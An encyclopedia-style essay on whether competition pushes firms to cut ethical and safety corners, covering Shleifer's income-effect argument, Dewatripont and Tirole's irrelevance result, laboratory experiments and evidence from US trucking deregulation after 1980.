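# Competitive pressure to cut ethical and safety corners to lower costs

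## The argument that competition spreads cost-saving misconduct

Corner-cutting means saving money or time by dropping an ethical or safety practice that the law or the public expects a firm to keep. A trucking company cuts corners when it keeps tired drivers on the road, an airline when it puts off maintenance, and a clothing supplier when it hires children because they cost less than adults. People usually attribute such conduct to the character of whoever is in charge, but according to an argument well over a century old, competition can also cause it. If one firm makes its goods cheaper through a forbidden practice, rivals that would rather behave well may have to adopt it too or lose their customers.

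In *Relation of the State to Industrial Action* (1887), the American economist Henry Carter Adams illustrated the argument with ten cotton manufacturers. Nine dislike working women and children for long hours and would gladly stop, but the tenth cares only about sales. Buyers do not ask about conditions in the mill, so the nine have to adopt the tenth man's methods. Adams concluded that the least scrupulous people in a trade set its standards, out of proportion to their importance in it. A New York printer told Adams that he could identify the employers responsible for the trade's harsh rules and low wages but was powerless to run his own shop differently.

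### Shleifer's argument

The modern version comes from the Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer, whose paper *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) assumes that a firm's owner values ethical conduct for its own sake. The owner pays for this conduct by giving up the profit that misconduct would bring. The paper treats ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it when their income rises and less when it falls.

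When a rival adopts a practice that most people condemn but that lowers its costs, it can charge less. The market price falls, and so does the income of an owner who has avoided the practice. With less income, that owner spends less on ethical conduct and at some point adopts the practice too. The strength of this response, called the income effect, depends on the firm's rents, the profits above what it needs to stay in business, because rents are what an owner can spend on conduct that does not pay for itself. An owner with no rents must match the rival's costs or leave the trade.

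A hypothetical firm sells 100,000 units a year. Each unit costs $9.00 to make cleanly and $8.50 to make by cutting corners.

| Market price | Income if clean | Income if cutting corners | Share of possible income a clean owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| $9.20 | $20,000 | $70,000 | 71% |
| $8.80 | loss of $20,000 | $30,000 | more than all of it |

Cutting corners saves 50 cents on each of 100,000 units, or $50,000, in every row. Refusing to cut corners therefore costs the owner the same amount at every price, but the owner becomes less able to afford it as the price falls. Suppose the owner will give up at most half of what the firm could earn. That owner stays clean at $10.00 but cuts corners once the price drops below $9.50, the price at which a clean firm still makes $50,000 a year. The income effect can therefore begin well before the firm is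 in danger. At $8.80, the owner's scruples matter little, because a clean firm loses money every year and lasts only as long as the owner's savings.

The example assumes that sales are fixed and that the market sets the price. These simplifications matter because Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) proved in *The Morality of Markets* that when prices are flexible and suppliers care about consequences, the intensity of competition need not change suppliers' ethical choices.

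### The debt to Becker

Shleifer took the idea from Gary Becker's 1957 book on discrimination, which treated prejudice as a taste that employers pay to indulge. An employer prejudiced against women hires too few of them and fills the places with equally skilled men who cost more. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (1999) summary of the model, unprejudiced employers in a perfectly competitive market have lower costs and eventually drive the prejudiced ones out of business, while prejudiced employers can survive in markets with little competition. The extra profits that firms earn when competition is weak can cover the cost of prejudice as well as the cost of ethical conduct. Becker had also noticed that monopolistic enterprises discriminated against black people more often, according to Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023).

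In both Becker's and Shleifer's accounts, an owner with a costly preference loses ground to owners without it. Becker's employer has a bad preference, as Dewatripont and Tirole point out in a footnote, because he wants to discriminate and this raises his wage bill. Shleifer's owner prefers to behave ethically, so competition worsens conduct in his account and improves it in Becker's. The effect of competition therefore depends on whether the misconduct raises or lowers costs.

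In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) said that what happens to discriminating employers depends on how tastes vary among potential employers and on how firms' output responds to their inputs. By the same reasoning, firms that don't cut corners disappear only if enough owners are willing to cut them and those owners can expand without their unit costs rising. If the corner-cutters can serve only a third of the market, the remaining buyers must still pay a price that keeps the other firms open.

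### Three routes by which a practice spreads

Shleifer's argument does not distinguish between three processes that leave different evidence. One is the income effect, in which an owner changes conduct after profits fall. There is some direct evidence that money affects conduct in this way. In *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman studied companies that had been short of finance but could suddenly raise it during the internet bubble. Their social conduct improved for a time relative to that of companies that had never been short of finance.

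A manager whose profits are still healthy may copy a competitor that has dropped a safeguard, either because the competitor got away with it or because the manager expects to lose the next order to it. Adams's nine manufacturers could be acting for either reason as much as out of poverty.

Selection spreads the practice even if nobody changes their mind. Lower-cost firms grow and higher-cost ones shrink or close, so the practice covers a larger share of the market. At $9.20 in the example, the corner-cutter has $70,000 a year to put into new capacity and the clean firm has $20,000. Adams argued that the more successfully the preachers of his day persuaded business people to follow their consciences, the faster business morals would sink, because people of conscience would quit and leave the trade to the rest.

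### Greed and financial distress

Shleifer wanted to explain how competition, "as opposed to greed", spreads misconduct. The table helps separate the two causes. An owner who cuts corners at $10.00 already has an income of $100,000 and wants another $50,000, which can fairly be called greed. At $8.80, an owner with no greed might cut the same corners to keep the workforce employed. Putting a more decent person in charge would help at $10.00 but do very little at $8.80.

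Financial distress, meaning losses or near-bankruptcy, is harder to separate from competition, which is only one of its causes. Others are heavy debts, bad management and recessions. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from American workplaces for 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries in the following year were higher by about 5.6 percent of the average rate. They also studied three outside shocks to companies' cash: a tax holiday on foreign profits in 2004, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries tended to fall when companies had more cash and rise when they had less. None of these shocks required a rival to cut its prices, so a link between financial distress and injuries is not by itself evidence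 that competition causes injuries.

Financial distress also adds a motive missing from Shleifer's account. In McManus and Schaur's model (*The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, 2014), an injury costs the firm money later through insurance premiums, lost reputation and less productive staff. A firm that closes avoids these later costs, so the likelier closure is, the less the manager expects an injury today to cost the firm, however the manager feels about the workers.

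High prices can also make corner-cutting more attractive. The example in the table fixes the saving at $50,000, but in a mine the gain from skipping safety training rises with the price of ore, because time spent on training is time not spent digging. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) followed American metal mines through three decades of world price changes. A 1 percent rise in the price of a mine's own metal led to 0.15 percent more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13 percent more safety violations. But when the price rose for a different metal, mined elsewhere by the same parent company, injuries at the first mine fell. That mine's owner had more cash and no extra reason to hurry production there. So Shleifer's income effect looks real in mining, but the incentive to produce more outweighs it when the price of a mine's own metal rises.

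### Shleifer's five examples

Shleifer illustrated the argument with five practices but did not test it on new data. One is child labor. A firm that hires children at lower cost can cut its price, and its competitors must do the same or close. Families also compete, and parents who send their children to work gain on those who do not. Whether competition spreads corruption depends on the kind of bribe. Paying a customs officer to overlook a larger tariff lowers a firm's costs, so price competition spreads the practice, and neither side has a reason to call the police. A bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to raises its costs, and the firm has good reason to complain.

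The next two examples come from the stock market bubble around 2000. If some executives can talk up a share price, shareholders gain from the inflated stock, and companies bid against each other for those executives even when they add nothing to profits. Companies can also gain by making their accounts look better than they are. A company with overvalued shares can raise money cheaply and use the shares to buy other companies, while an honest rival may be bought. The last example is the commercial university. Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, had complained about universities making money from athletics, research and online courses. Shleifer replied that universities compete fiercely for faculty and students, and that those that earn more can attract better ones.

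The later examples fit the model less well. Child labor and tariff bribes match it closely, but the account of executive pay depends on the stock market mispricing companies, and, as Shleifer noted, universities' commercial activities raise revenue rather than lower costs. He sought to explain why condemned practices spread, without assuming that all of them are harmful. For some poor families, he wrote, the alternative to child labor is malnutrition.

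### Remedies and the long run

Shleifer considered three remedies and had little confidence in any of them. Consumers might pay more for goods made ethically, but "in the short run people want cheaper shoes", and a subcontractor that refuses to employ children will go out of business before public taste changes. Moral persuasion works best on firms with rents, meaning those that earn more than their costs require. Protesters can influence Nike, which earns rents from its brand, and might restrain a university with a large endowment, but they have little influence over a supplier with no margin. The third remedy is regulation, but Shleifer expected governments usually to lose when they fight a practice that cuts costs, especially where their enforcement powers are limited.

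Adams had been more hopeful about the law. If the state forbids all ten manufacturers to use child labor, the nine who wanted to avoid it can do so, and competition continues with adult workers. He called this raising the "plane of competition". The two views differ mostly over enforcement, and the earlier example shows why it matters. If inspectors catch one corner-cutting firm in ten each year, the fine must exceed $500,000 to outweigh a yearly saving of $50,000. A firm earning $30,000 cannot pay that, and its owner knows it. If inspectors catch half of them, a fine of a little over $100,000 is enough.

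Shleifer nevertheless denied that stronger competition was making the world less ethical. He argued that competition drives innovation and growth, and that richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behavior, through government enforcement and private choice. Their ideas of right and wrong also shift from loyalty to their own group toward cooperation with everyone.

This is consistent with the first half of Shleifer's argument, because the owner's profits shrink while the society around the owner grows richer. Still, any improvement in conduct has to come from governments and private buyers, whose short-run powers he had just doubted. He answers that moral and regulatory sanctions both work better in rich countries. That is plausible, but a clean firm facing a price of $8.80 cannot wait for sanctions to improve, and he does not estimate how long that takes.

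### What would count as evidence

Finding more misconduct in crowded industries would be weak evidence that competition causes it. As Flammer (2015) points out in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, far-sighted chief executives may prefer less competitive industries, and some firms may invest in social responsibility to keep rivals away. A fair test would compare firms whose competition rose for reasons outside their control, such as a tariff cut or a surge of imports, with similar firms that did not face the increase. Enforcement and technology would also have to stay constant, since a government that opens a market may also cut back its inspections, and new machines can make work safer or more dangerous regardless of competition.

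McManus and Schaur came close to this design. They used the growth of Chinese imports into the United States between 1996 and 2007, which averaged about 128 percent over five years across industries. Growth of that size raised the growth of injury rates by about 13 percentage points at the smallest tenth of plants and about 10 points at the median plant, with no clear effect at the largest. Yet Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, found that industries more exposed to Chinese imports had lower injury rates, apparently because dangerous jobs had disappeared faster than safe ones. As Lai and colleagues note, both findings can be true, since a surviving small plant may become more dangerous while its industry loses its most dangerous jobs and becomes safer on average. Answering the question therefore requires following the same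 workplaces over time rather than relying on industry averages.

If rents protect good conduct, competition should also do less damage in firms that have more of them. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in American manufacturing, where Chinese imports worsened worker safety less in firms with more distinctive products or more concentrated markets. But they traced part of the harm to workers who complied less with safety rules because they feared for their jobs, and that part does not involve the owners' ethics.

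Some evidence suggests that competition can improve corporate conduct. Flammer compared 254 American companies hit by large tariff cuts with matched companies that were not, and found that the exposed companies increased their social responsibility efforts, mainly toward customers and employees. Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, found a similar response to tougher competition laws across 48 countries. These results count against any claim that competition worsens every kind of conduct. But at least Flammer's result is less direct evidence about corner-cutting, because her index counts a company's recorded strengths and leaves out its recorded failings, so a company could score higher by starting a volunteering program even if it had stopped replacing worn valves.

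Injury records can miss injuries that workers hide for fear of dismissal. Import competition makes dismissal more likely, so it may reduce reported injuries even as actual injuries rise. McManus and Schaur therefore made separate estimates for injuries of different severity, because serious injuries are harder to hide.

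## Theoretical objections and laboratory tests

People who do something objectionable for money often say that someone else would do it if they refused. Arms exporters say this about selling to dictators, and doctors say it about prescribing opioids to patients who want them. This reasoning, called the replacement effect, seems to support the argument that competition spreads misconduct, because a firm with many rivals can be fairly sure that one of them will take the business it turns down. Dewatripont and Tirole granted that suppliers have scruples and that customers may reward bad conduct, and still found that stronger competition need not make suppliers behave worse. Their irrelevance result depends on three conditions: suppliers can change their prices, they care about the consequences of what they do, and the cost of good conduct rises in proportion to sales.

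### The irrelevance result

Each supplier in the model chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct. Better conduct may raise costs, as when a factory stops using child labor, or put customers off, as when a doctor refuses to sign false sick notes. The supplier wants profit but also cares about harm, and counts two tons of carbon emissions as twice as bad as one.

Customers compare net prices, meaning money prices adjusted for how they feel about a supplier's conduct. Suppose patients would pay $1 more per visit to see a doctor who signs false notes. A strict doctor charging $60 then competes equally with a lenient one charging $61. The strict doctor can either keep the old fee and lose some patients or cut it by $1 and keep them all. The table gives hypothetical figures for a practice with 100 patients.

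| Market | Profit per visit | Patients lost by being strict at the old fee | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition | $50 | 2 | $100 |
| Strong competition | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| Strong competition, fee fixed by law | $50 | 10 | $500 |

When doctors set their own fees, strictness drives away five times as many patients under strong competition as under weak competition, which is the effect critics of competition have in mind. But strong competition also lowers the fee, so the doctor loses only a fifth as much profit on each lost patient, and the two changes cancel out. This happens because, at the most profitable fee, charging another dollar would lose about as much through departing patients as it would bring in from the rest. The more readily patients leave, the lower the profit per visit at which that balance is reached.

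Strictness therefore costs $1 per patient in both markets. A doctor who would give up $1.50 per patient to avoid the harm of false notes is strict in both, and one who would give up only 50 cents is lenient in both. The fee cut also weakens the excuse that another doctor will write the notes anyway. A doctor who turns patients away prevents little harm if they get their notes elsewhere, but one who charges $1 less keeps them as patients without giving them false notes.

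The algebra is short. Let *a* be the level of ethical conduct, *p̂* the net price, *c*(*a*) the cost of a unit, and *φ*(*a*) the amount by which customers mark the product down because of that conduct. If they like good conduct, *φ*(*a*) is negative. The money price is then *p̂* − *φ*(*a*). Let *W*(*a*) be the good done per unit and *α* the weight the supplier gives it. A supplier who considers only the effects of its own sales maximizes

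[*p̂* − *φ*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) + *αW*(*a*)] × *D*(*p̂*)

where *D* is the number of units sold, which depends only on net prices. Conduct appears only inside the brackets, so the best choice of *a* is the same however many customers there are and however readily they leave. It satisfies

*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)

Suppliers improve their conduct until the last improvement is worth as much to them as it costs in production and price concessions. Dewatripont and Tirole prove the same result for suppliers who care about the harm done by their whole industry and for firms that compete over quantities instead of prices. The result also holds for a cartel, which charges more than competing firms would but behaves no better.

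### Fixed prices

The last row of the table covers markets where the law fixes the fee, as it does for notaries, taxis and doctors in some countries. Patients are now more willing to leave, but each is still worth $50 to the doctor. Strictness therefore costs $5 per patient, and the doctor who would give up only $1.50 to stay strict gives in. Raising a fixed fee has a similar effect, because it makes each patient worth more to the doctor. In such markets, competition worsens conduct if customers want misconduct, as critics of competition argue, but improves it if customers want good conduct, because suppliers can't compete on price.

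Fixed prices can also leave a market stuck with bad conduct. In an earlier version of their paper, Dewatripont and Tirole considered two identical suppliers who must charge the same price to customers who all prefer the laxer one. If both are lax, a supplier who turns strict loses every customer to the other and prevents no harm, so neither changes. If both are strict, a supplier who turns lax wins the whole market but becomes responsible for all the harm in it, which may deter both. The same suppliers could end up with either standard, depending on where they started.

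### Firms that cannot run at a loss

A strict doctor can cut the fee by $1 only if each visit earns at least $1 in profit. If competition pushes a lenient doctor's profit down to 60 cents, a strict doctor with the same costs who charges $1 less loses 40 cents per patient. A rich and devoted doctor might accept that loss, but most firms have to break even, so they must relax their standards until they can match their rivals' net price. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers favor misconduct and competition is very intense, all suppliers converge on the standard of the least ethical for-profit firm.

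Not-for-profit organizations face the same pressure. In the model, a market made up entirely of not-for-profits behaves as society would want, but under intense competition a single for-profit entrant brings them all down to its own standard, which can still be decent. Nurses who accept lower pay to work in an ethical hospital make ethical conduct cheaper for every hospital, even the least ethical, and investors who accept lower returns have the same effect.

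There is some evidence that not-for-profit hospitals become more like for-profit ones when the two compete. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock, which found that the pay and turnover of managers at not-for-profit hospitals depended more on financial results when those hospitals faced more for-profit competition. This change in managers' incentives may or may not affect patients. Dewatripont and Tirole recommend sheltering not-for-profits from for-profit rivals rather than weakening competition in general.

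In the model, managers' pay also affects their conduct. A doctor who keeps all the profit and would give up $1.50 per patient for a cause would give up $3 of an employer's profit for it if paid half the profit, since the doctor would still lose only $1.50. Tying pay more closely to profit therefore worsens conduct even if competition stays the same. Dewatripont and Tirole cite research on American nursing homes which found that private equity ownership raised short-term deaths among Medicare patients by 10 percent, or about 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. Private equity firms usually reward managers heavily for profit, but the homes they bought also spent more on interest and rent, so financial distress could explain some of the additional deaths.

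### Costs and scruples that do not grow with sales

The two effects cancel out only if both the cost of good conduct and the owner's concern about harm grow in proportion to sales. If either is fixed, conduct depends on the firm's size, which competition can increase or reduce. If new entrants halve the sales of the firm in the earlier example, its yearly saving from cutting corners falls from $50,000 to $25,000.

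Some owners feel equally bad about breaking a rule on one unit or on 100,000. If breaking the rule feels like losing $30,000, such an owner breaks it before the entrants arrive, when doing so saves more than that, and keeps it afterwards, when lower sales have reduced the saving. More competition improves conduct in this case. But stricter antitrust enforcement, which also strengthens competition, can lead each firm to sell more, which increases the temptation to break the rule. An owner who follows Kant's categorical imperative, choosing as if every rival would make the same choice, behaves well however strong competition is.

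A fixed fine affects a firm without scruples similarly. Baumann and Friehe (2016), in *Competitive Pressure and Corporate Crime*, studied illegal ways of lowering production costs. They combined Becker's theory of crime, in which people break the law when the gain exceeds the expected punishment, with a model in which firms sit around a circle and customers prefer the nearest. When the punishment includes a fixed fine, having more firms leads to less crime. With an expected fine of $30,000, the firm in the example stops breaking the law once its sales have halved. Competition can also grow if products become more alike while the number of firms stays the same. A cost saving then wins more customers from rivals, but each customer brings in less profit, so crime can rise or fall depending on how much it lowers costs.

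Competition has the opposite effect on safeguards with a fixed cost. An inspector on a salary of $30,000 costs 30 cents per unit when the firm sells 100,000 units, but 60 cents if new entrants cut its sales to 50,000. An owner who thinks inspection is worth 40 cents per unit employs the inspector at the higher volume but not at the lower one. New entrants could therefore make a firm more likely to obey the law but less likely to inspect its machines.

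### The disagreement with Shleifer

In Shleifer's model, the owner becomes less willing to pay for ethical conduct as income falls. The supplier in Dewatripont and Tirole's model adds profit to the value it places on consequences, so a dollar counts the same whether the supplier is rich or poor. In the earlier example, a supplier who values clean production at 60 cents per unit would rather stay clean than save 50 cents, whether the price is $10.00 or $9.20. The original owner in that example, whose scruples depend on income, has already abandoned clean production at $9.20.

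The better assumption probably depends on who owns the firm. A family workshop's profit is the family's income, while a shareholder with stakes in hundreds of companies hardly notices a bad year at one of them. The income effect should therefore be strongest in small, owner-run firms. Still, the studies described earlier of mining and of companies short of finance suggest that money also affects conduct in large companies.

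Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, argue that Dewatripont and Tirole gave too little weight to the need to break even. When they added this requirement to the model, the owner's conscience counted for less, even though they also assumed that customers prefer ethical firms, which should favor good conduct. The key condition divides the term for the owner's conscience, *αW*′(*a*), by 1 + *γ*, where *γ* measures how much the owner would gain from being allowed to run a slightly larger loss. As competition intensifies, *γ* can grow without limit, and in the limit conduct depends only on what customers will pay for.

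This objection seems right. Dewatripont and Tirole themselves say that authorities can safely encourage competition as long as firms do not differ much in greed. The irrelevance result is a good reply to the claim that competition always worsens conduct, but it is weakest where margins are thin and one rival has no scruples, the case that worried Adams in the cotton trade. It also does not show that firms behave well, since, as Ponthière and Stevens point out, conduct that does not depend on competition may still be bad.

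### What customers can see

Customers in the original model know how each supplier behaves. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) assume instead that customers know only the average conduct of an industry. Volkswagen's emissions scandal, for example, damaged the reputation of other carmakers too.

Suppose customers would pay $1 more per unit if an industry were clean, and cleaning up costs 50 cents per unit. Even a monopolist with no scruples would clean up. If only one of ten equal firms does so, it improves the industry average by a tenth, so it can charge only about 10 cents more, which is less than its cost, and its nine rivals can raise their prices by the same amount without cleaning up. Good conduct is then a public good, and each firm contributes less to it as the number of firms grows. If customers prefer misconduct, competition instead weakens the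 incentive to misbehave, because no firm gains much from its own bad behavior. In both cases, the owner's conscience has the same effect as before.

This assumption is more realistic than full knowledge when shoppers cannot check working conditions in a distant factory. Baland and Ferroni mention fair-trade labels as one remedy, since they let customers reward a particular firm.

Even well-informed customers may not pay for what they believe in. Ponthière and Stevens cite research by Frey and Pirscher in which a sizable share of people cared about the welfare of farm animals but would not pay more to improve it. Such reluctance worsens conduct whether competition is weak or strong, so it does not by itself make competition harmful.

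### Experiments with mice and polluting products

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which participants could either take money and let a mouse die or give up the money and save the mouse. Those who decided alone were more willing to give up the money than those who traded in a market. As Ponthière and Stevens summarize the explanation, people in a market share the guilt with others, see other people trading and conclude that it is acceptable, and focus on money.

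Breyer and Weimann criticized the experiment's assumptions and conclusions in 2015, and later experiments with other designs gave mixed results. The experiment is hard to apply to corner-cutting mainly because it compares deciding alone with trading. A trader has a partner, a price to agree on and other trades to watch, and any of these could change behavior without rivalry between sellers. The irrelevance result, by contrast, concerns people already in a market when competition increases.

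Falk, Neuber and Szech tested the replacement effect more directly in 2020. In one condition, as Dewatripont and Tirole describe it, a single participant chose between 10 euros and the life of a mouse. In the other, a participant who gave up the 10 euros saved the mouse only if seven others did the same. Many more people kept the money in the second condition. Participants seem to have cared about whether their sacrifice would achieve anything, as Dewatripont and Tirole assume, and not only about avoiding wrongdoing themselves. But nobody could adjust a price, so the experiment resembles the fixed-fee market, where the model also predicts worse conduct. Bartling and Özdemir found in 2023 that people use the replacement excuse less when there is a strong social norm against the act.

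An experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao, published in 2015, comes closer to the irrelevance result because its sellers controlled both price and conduct. They could offer a clean product that was expensive to make or a cheaper one that harmed people outside the market. More competition did not reduce the concern participants showed for those people. Weber and Zhang later found that when buyers will pay more to a seller who supports their values, sellers spend money to show that support. These experiments fit the theory fairly well, since conduct did not worsen when sellers could set their own prices but did when the stakes were fixed.

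### Forty-five designs for one question

Each of these results comes from a single experimental design, and a different design might have given a different answer. To measure how much the design matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior, with one competitive and one control condition. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, and the organizers chose 50 at random. Forty-five of those teams delivered working software, and 18,123 people took part in January 2022, about 400 per design.

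Of the 45 designs, 23 measured cheating or deception, nine donations, nine generosity to other participants, and four something else. In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores for 10 pence per correct answer. In the competitive condition, they earned another 70 pence for reporting more than a randomly chosen opponent. The measure of immorality was how far they exaggerated. In another design, the competitors did a dull task in groups of 25 for a single £10 prize, and afterwards everyone decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

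On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by about 0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144) when the organizers analyzed every design in the same way. The teams' own analyses gave almost the same figure. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behavior follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.086 means a randomly chosen competitor behaves worse than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 52 times in 100.

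Results differed between designs by more than chance would explain. The true effect varied with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. On those figures, competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues calculated that a team running one randomly chosen design could expect a result between a worsening of 0.48 and an improvement of 0.31. Published results that seem to contradict each other may therefore each be accurate for the design that produced them.

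Even the small average is somewhat uncertain. In four designs, people dropped out of the competitive and control conditions at different rates, and excluding those four reduces the effect to about 0.065. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher for quality showed no clear effect, though the ratings explained almost none of the variation between designs.

How far the average result applies to markets depends on the kind of competition tested. In the puzzle design, competition added a fixed reward for lying, whereas in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, stronger competition reduces the value of each customer and therefore the reward for misconduct. In the charity design, participants decided what to give after the contest had ended, so the experiment measured whether competing makes people less generous afterwards. Neither experiment put participants in the position of a firm that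 must match a rival's lower costs.

### From participants to firms

An experimenter can assign people to competition at random, which rarely happens in markets or under government policy. This rules out the possibility that less scrupulous people chose the more competitive setting. The makeup of the samples is less of a problem than it may seem. In Huber and colleagues' sample, 39 percent were students and 34 percent worked full time, and no evidence suggests that managers are innately more or less ethical than other people. But managers have been through years of hiring and promotion, and they act in view of colleagues, lawyers and owners, whereas online participants compete for small sums against strangers they will not meet again.

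Such experiments are best at testing whether rivalry changes how people weigh money against harm. They are much weaker tests of Shleifer's income effect, since winning or losing 70 pence does not make anyone noticeably richer or poorer. They also leave out selection when every participant stays to the end and nobody can expand by taking over a loser's business.

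## American trucking after deregulation in 1980

The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 exposed thousands of American trucking companies to price competition and left the federal safety rules in place. This comes close to the fair test described earlier, because competition rose for reasons outside any one carrier's control. But other things changed too. Regulators had begun loosening the economic rules by 1978, a recession followed in 1981, and in 1982 Congress set up a program to help states inspect more trucks.

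### What the Act changed

From 1935, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, controlled which routes a trucking company could serve, what goods it could carry and what it could charge. As Tang (1999) explains in *Impacts of Deregulation on the Performance of Trucking Firms*, a newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service or else buy another carrier's operating rights. Groups of carriers called rate bureaus set most prices together, under an exemption from antitrust law.

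The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 shifted the burden of proof to existing carriers, which could now keep a newcomer out only by showing that its entry would go against the public interest. Carriers could expand into new routes almost freely, and more of them could negotiate contracts with individual customers without filing their rates. The Act also curbed collective pricing. In 1994 Congress removed most of the remaining controls, including the states' power to dictate routes and rates within their borders.

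Federal limits on driving hours and maintenance rules stayed in force. The inspection program eventually helped 48 states build up their enforcement, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gearing Up for Safety* (1988), a report for Congress.

The number of carriers with federal operating authority rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 36,948 in 1986, according to figures cited by Alexander in *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety*. Most of the growth was in carriers with revenue below $1 million a year. Many had already been hauling their owners' goods or goods exempt from regulation. They added capacity to the market at about the time the recession reduced freight. Inflation-adjusted rates for large customers fell, other rates rose more slowly than consumer prices, and carriers' costs rose faster than their rates. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that fewer than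 200 carriers a year merged or went out of business in the late 1970s, compared with more than 1,500 in 1986.

Profit margins after deregulation never rose above 3 percent and were often well below 2 percent, according to research that Tang cites. At a 2 percent margin, a carrier with $1 million in annual revenue earns $20,000, so skipping $5,000 of brake repairs raises that year's profit by a quarter. Regulation had given carriers extra profits, which they shared with unionized drivers. Alexander notes that drivers' wages fell once competition removed those profits.

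### How competition could affect crashes

A carrier short of money can put off repairs, keep using old trucks or give drivers schedules they can meet only by speeding or working illegal hours. Defective brakes were the most common vehicle violation that roadside inspectors found in the 1980s. Many drivers considered radar detectors essential for meeting the delivery times that customers and freight brokers demanded. Easier entry into the industry also brought in inexperienced operators, and cheaper trucking put more trucks on the road.

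Deregulation could also reduce crashes, for example by letting carriers take shorter routes. Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, pointed out that earlier work had considered only the pressure on safety spending, not changes in routes and total mileage. If a carrier's license had forced it to haul a load 500 miles and it could now take a direct route of 450 miles, its crash rate per mile could rise by 11 percent without causing more crashes per load. But if lower prices bring in enough new freight, total crashes can rise even when each mile becomes safer.

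Alexander also argued that safety might improve because drivers expect higher pay for more dangerous work, so a carrier can pay them less if it trains them better or buys safer equipment. He doubted that owners would neglect safety when their future profits depend on safe and punctual deliveries. That doubt is reasonable for a carrier that expects to stay in business, but less so for one that may close within the year.

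Even a financially healthy carrier pays for only part of the harm from a crash, because much of the cost falls on injured people, rescuers and delayed travelers. Most of those killed are in other vehicles. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) reports that crashes involving combination trucks (those pulling trailers) killed roughly 500 truck drivers and 2,800 occupants of other vehicles a year between 2016 and 2021.

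### The national crash record

Deaths per truck mile were rising in the late 1970s and fell after the Act. The figures in the table come from *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers.

| Year | Deaths in large-truck crashes | Truck miles (billions) | Car occupants killed per 100 million truck miles | Truck occupants killed per 100 million truck miles |
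|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4,483 | 81 | 3.53 | 1.18 |
| 1979 | 6,702 | 109 | 3.94 | 1.31 |
| 1986 | 5,579 | 127 | 3.02 | 0.73 |
| 1996 | 5,142 | 183 | 2.16 | 0.34 |
| 2006 | 5,027 | 223 | 1.61 | 0.36 |

These figures rule out a large increase in the death rate after deregulation, but they cannot show what the rate would have been without it. Drunk driving, for example, was declining for other reasons. Among truck drivers killed in crashes, the share with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 percent fell from 17 percent in 1982 to 9 percent in 1990. Crashes followed a different pattern from deaths. The number of heavy-truck crashes rose by 15 percent between 1981 and 1986, slightly faster than mileage.

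Traynor and McCarthy used accident data to estimate the combined effect of changes in safety spending, routes and mileage. They concluded that deregulation had not made the roads more dangerous and may have made them safer. In his doctoral thesis, *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety*, Traynor found that trucks had become safer relative to other vehicles. This comparison helps rule out causes that affected all traffic, such as better roads.

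Traynor's data came from California, and Alexander cautioned that the result might not hold nationwide. He proposed pooling data from many states and controlling for differences in speed enforcement and vehicle inspections. Otherwise, if a state happened to hire more highway police in the 1980s, deregulation could look safer than it was.

The Office of Technology Assessment found no clear link between economic deregulation and safety. Good data from before 1980 were scarce, and deregulation coincided with the recession and other policy changes, such as allowing longer and wider trailers on interstate highways. The office did find that carriers in financial difficulty maintained their trucks less well and tended to run older ones.

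### Weak carriers and new carriers

*Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates*, a 1992 Virginia Tech study, tested whether a carrier's finances affected its preventable accidents and compared the relationship in 1975–76 with that in 1985–86. Its premise was that struggling carriers would cut costs in dangerous ways unless union contracts prevented managers from changing work rules.

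After deregulation, the link between finances and accidents became stronger at union carriers and at carriers that relied on owner-operators, drivers who own their trucks, but unexpectedly became weaker at nonunion carriers. These results give little support to the idea that union contracts protect safety when money is short. A contract might stop managers from lengthening shifts but leave them free to postpone repairs. Selection could explain part of the nonunion result, since carriers that had failed by 1985 could not appear in the later figures.

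The study also criticized the habit of blaming individual drivers. If managers' demands would push almost anyone into driving unsafely, firing one driver leaves the next facing the same demands. Drivers have a legal right to refuse unsafe work, but refusing does not change the schedule.

New carriers had worse records than established ones. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Study Shows Safety "Learning Curve" for New Carriers* (2000) describes three federal studies. The first, in 1988, found that new carriers crashed more often and were less likely to comply with safety rules. The second, ten years later, found far more violations at carriers less than two years old, with a steady decline as carriers gained experience, but no link between a carrier's age and its accident rate. But in the third, published in 2000, nearly half of new carriers had accident rates in the worst quarter of the industry, compared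 with less than a quarter of experienced carriers.

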